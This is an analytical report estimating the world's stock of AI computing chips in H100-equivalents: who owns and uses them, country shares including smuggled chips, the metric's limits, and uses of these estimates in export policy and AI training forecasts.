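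Extending the 2.5-fold trend from the end of 2025 gives sales of about 9 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026 and a cumulative total of 42 million. These figures may be slightly high. Nvidia's revenue for its quarter to October implied 1.9 million packages, or 4.8 million H100e if they were all Blackwells, and Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter. If the other makers had doubled their output since late 2025, the quarter's total would be 8 million. About 40 million H100e sold by September 2026 is a reasonable working figure.

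### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI has published totals for Google and Meta. The figures below for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are calculated from their estimated shares of Nvidia's revenue.

Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, of which about 12.6 million went to customers outside China. Hyperscalers pay 5% to 10% less per chip than other buyers, so their share of the chips is larger than their share of the revenue. If *h* is the hyperscalers' share of the market and *d* is their discount, Epoch AI multiplies each company's chip count by:

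(1 − hd) ÷ (1 − d)

With a 50% share and a 7.5% discount, the factor is 1.04. Microsoft's 21% of revenue then gives 12.6 million × 0.21 × 1.04, or about 2.8 million H100e.

| Owner, end of 2025 | Million H100e | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 | Epoch AI |
| Microsoft | 2.8 | 21% of Nvidia's revenue; leaves out AMD chips |
| Meta | 2.3 | Epoch AI |
| Amazon | 2.1 | 9% of Nvidia's revenue, plus 1.4 million Trainium2s |
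| Oracle | 1.0 | 7.5% of Nvidia's revenue |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | Epoch AI; includes chips in storage |
| xAI | 0.55 | Epoch AI; counts only running data centres |

The calculated figures for the five hyperscalers add up to 13.2 million H100e, a million less than the 14.2 million that 71% of 20 million would give. Microsoft's AMD chips and Amazon's older chips explain part of the gap, so the calculated figures are probably a little low.

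Epoch AI cannot assign roughly a quarter of the computing power of Nvidia's chips to a named owner. This remainder is about 3.3 million H100e, more than any single company except Google owns, and neoclouds may hold most of it. Nvidia said that 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025 came from "sovereign AI", its term for projects that build up a country's own AI capacity. But private companies own many of those projects, and some of those companies are neoclouds. The remainder would also include smuggled chips, because Epoch AI assumes that none were recorded as sales to the largest buyers.

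Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses informal ownership categories. It counts a data centre as a technology company's even when outside investors own part of it. It also counts every TPU sold through 2025 as Google's, but this approach will no longer work for 2026 because Anthropic has begun buying its own TPUs.

### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in a list of owners, but both are near the top of a list of users. Epoch AI estimates how much computing power five leading developers had for research, training and running their models in December 2025:

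| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of the computing power in operation if chips take one quarter to install, and 51% if they take two. The rest runs recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and other cloud customers' work. By this estimate, even Google, by far the largest owner, gives DeepMind less than half of its chips.

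The estimate for OpenAI is the best supported. The company disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, which Epoch AI divides among Nvidia's chip models in proportion to Nvidia's sales. This gives about 890 H100e per megawatt, or about 1.7 million H100e in total. If the 1.9 gigawatts included cooling and other building loads, the total would be only a little over a million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending gives 1.64 million, which supports the higher estimate.

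Anthropic's figure is based on a weaker source, a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That would be 74% of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference. Anthropic's total also includes the chips that cloud companies use to sell access to its models, while OpenAI's leaves out those that Microsoft uses for the same purpose. Including Microsoft's could raise OpenAI's total by up to 25%, to about 2.2 million H100e.

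Anthropic has grown quickly since then. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At $1.50 to $2.50 per H100e-hour, the range Epoch AI used for Anthropic's 2024 costs, that would pay for 1.8 million to 3 million H100e over the quarter. Rental prices rose in 2026, so the number is more likely to be in the lower half of that range.

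### Three ways to count a country's share

If an American cloud company installs 100,000 GB200s in Malaysia and rents them to a Chinese developer, their computing power, equivalent to 253,000 H100s, counts toward the United States by ownership, Malaysia by location and China by use. All three are correct, so a country's total is hard to interpret unless its author states whether it measures ownership, location or use.

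| What the share measures | United States | China | Others | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's nationality, end of 2025 | at least 79% | 6%, or 9% with smuggled chips | 12–15%, some of it American | Sales divided among buyers |
| Where chips ended up, since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% | Customs records and Chinese production |
| Where new chips went, first half of 2026 | 78% | – | – | The same |

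The American share by ownership counts the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave, xAI and Tesla. It is a minimum, because the unassigned remainder includes other American companies. China's 6% consists of about 400,000 H100e of legally sold Nvidia chips, 700,000 from Huawei and a small number from Cambricon. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips brings China's total to about 1.8 million H100e.

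The location figures come from Epoch AI's chip imports data. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) explains that import data can be used to locate chips because Taiwan packages nearly all advanced AI chips, so most of them cross a border on their way to a buyer. According to the same article, China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10% of the computing power, so its average chip is about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere.

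Counting known data centres is another way to locate computing power, but it misses unreported sites. For this reason, the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in its charts of AI clusters as lower bounds.

Recent reports suggest that China's total could be higher than the ownership method implies. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If that figure covers all the computing equipment, it equals about 1 million H100e for H100s or 1.8 million for GB200s. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate of 660,000 H100e stops at the end of 2025, so chips that arrived in 2026 may explain part of the difference.

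Other chips are hard to assign to a firm or country. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting to enter mainland China. These unused chips equal a third of the 1.8 million H100e above.

Shares by user are the least documented because they depend on rental contracts that companies rarely publish. US rules generally permit Chinese customers to rent chips in other countries, and ByteDance is one of Oracle's cloud customers. Neither the ownership data nor the smuggling estimate includes this use.

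### What H100e leaves out

The H100e unit reflects only peak 8-bit speed, and by that measure Huawei's 910C counts as 0.79 of an H100. But the 910C has more memory, 128 gigabytes to the H100's 80, so a model that needed 400 gigabytes would take five H100s but only four 910Cs. Which chip is better therefore depends on whether the job needs more speed or more memory.

Equal H100e totals can therefore hide large differences in memory:

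| Chip | Chips in 1 million H100e | Total memory (million gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,000,000 | 80 |
| H200 | 1,000,000 | 141 |
| Huawei 910C | 1,270,000 | 162 |
| GB200 | 395,000 | 76 |

The choice of number format can also change a chip's score. Epoch AI uses 8-bit speeds because developers now commonly train and run models in that format, but its 2024 estimate of chip ownership used 16-bit speeds. Most chips score the same either way because, like the H100, they run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. A chip that matched the H100 at 16 bits but ran no faster at 8 bits would count as one H100e under the old method and half of one under the new.

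H100e also ignores how fast chips exchange data, which matters when a model is spread over many of them. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index, which adds memory and communication between chips to the comparison. Using it, Epoch found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6 times. An analyst who relied on H100e would have underestimated the growth in this capacity by more than 40%.

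### Uses in export policy

US licensing policy for the H200 requires evidence that exports to China will not reduce the chip-making capacity available to American customers. Epoch AI notes that its component estimates can be used to test this condition.

A simple version of the test counts only memory. A million new H200s would need 141 million gigabytes of memory, or about 3% of the 4.1 billion that forecasts imply for 2026. The same memory would be enough for 490,000 B300s. If each B300 counts as 2.53 H100e, like a GB200, American buyers would give up 1.24 million H100e so that China could receive 1 million. This assumes that memory is the scarcest component and that the B300 could use the same supply. The calculation doesn't apply to H200s that Nvidia has already made, because exporting them takes up no new capacity.

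Smuggling estimates are also used in the debate over whether chips should report their location. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. This closely matches ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100e. If that is the source, the number of physical chips was probably lower, since many of those smuggled in 2025 were more powerful Blackwells. Demand for such estimates is unlikely to fade soon. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes US policy as caught between bargaining with China over controls and enforcing them strictly.

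### Uses in forecasts of AI training

Forecasters use the stock to judge how long developers can keep increasing the computing power behind their models. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the stock would grow 2.25 times a year from March 2025 and reach 100 million H100e by December 2027. Sales have so far exceeded that projection. If the computing power sold each quarter keeps growing 2.5 times a year, the cumulative total will pass 100 million in the third quarter of 2027 and reach about 136 million by the end of the year.

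Leading developers' computing power has grown faster than the world total because they have taken a larger share of it, which cannot continue indefinitely. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their own every year while the total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, their computing power could grow only about as fast as chip production. For it to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

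These forecasts cover all of a developer's computing power, but training uses only part of it. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 capacity to serve users and the other half for research and development. In 2024, most of its research and development capacity went to experiments rather than final training runs. A developer could therefore move capacity from other work to train a larger model without adding chips.
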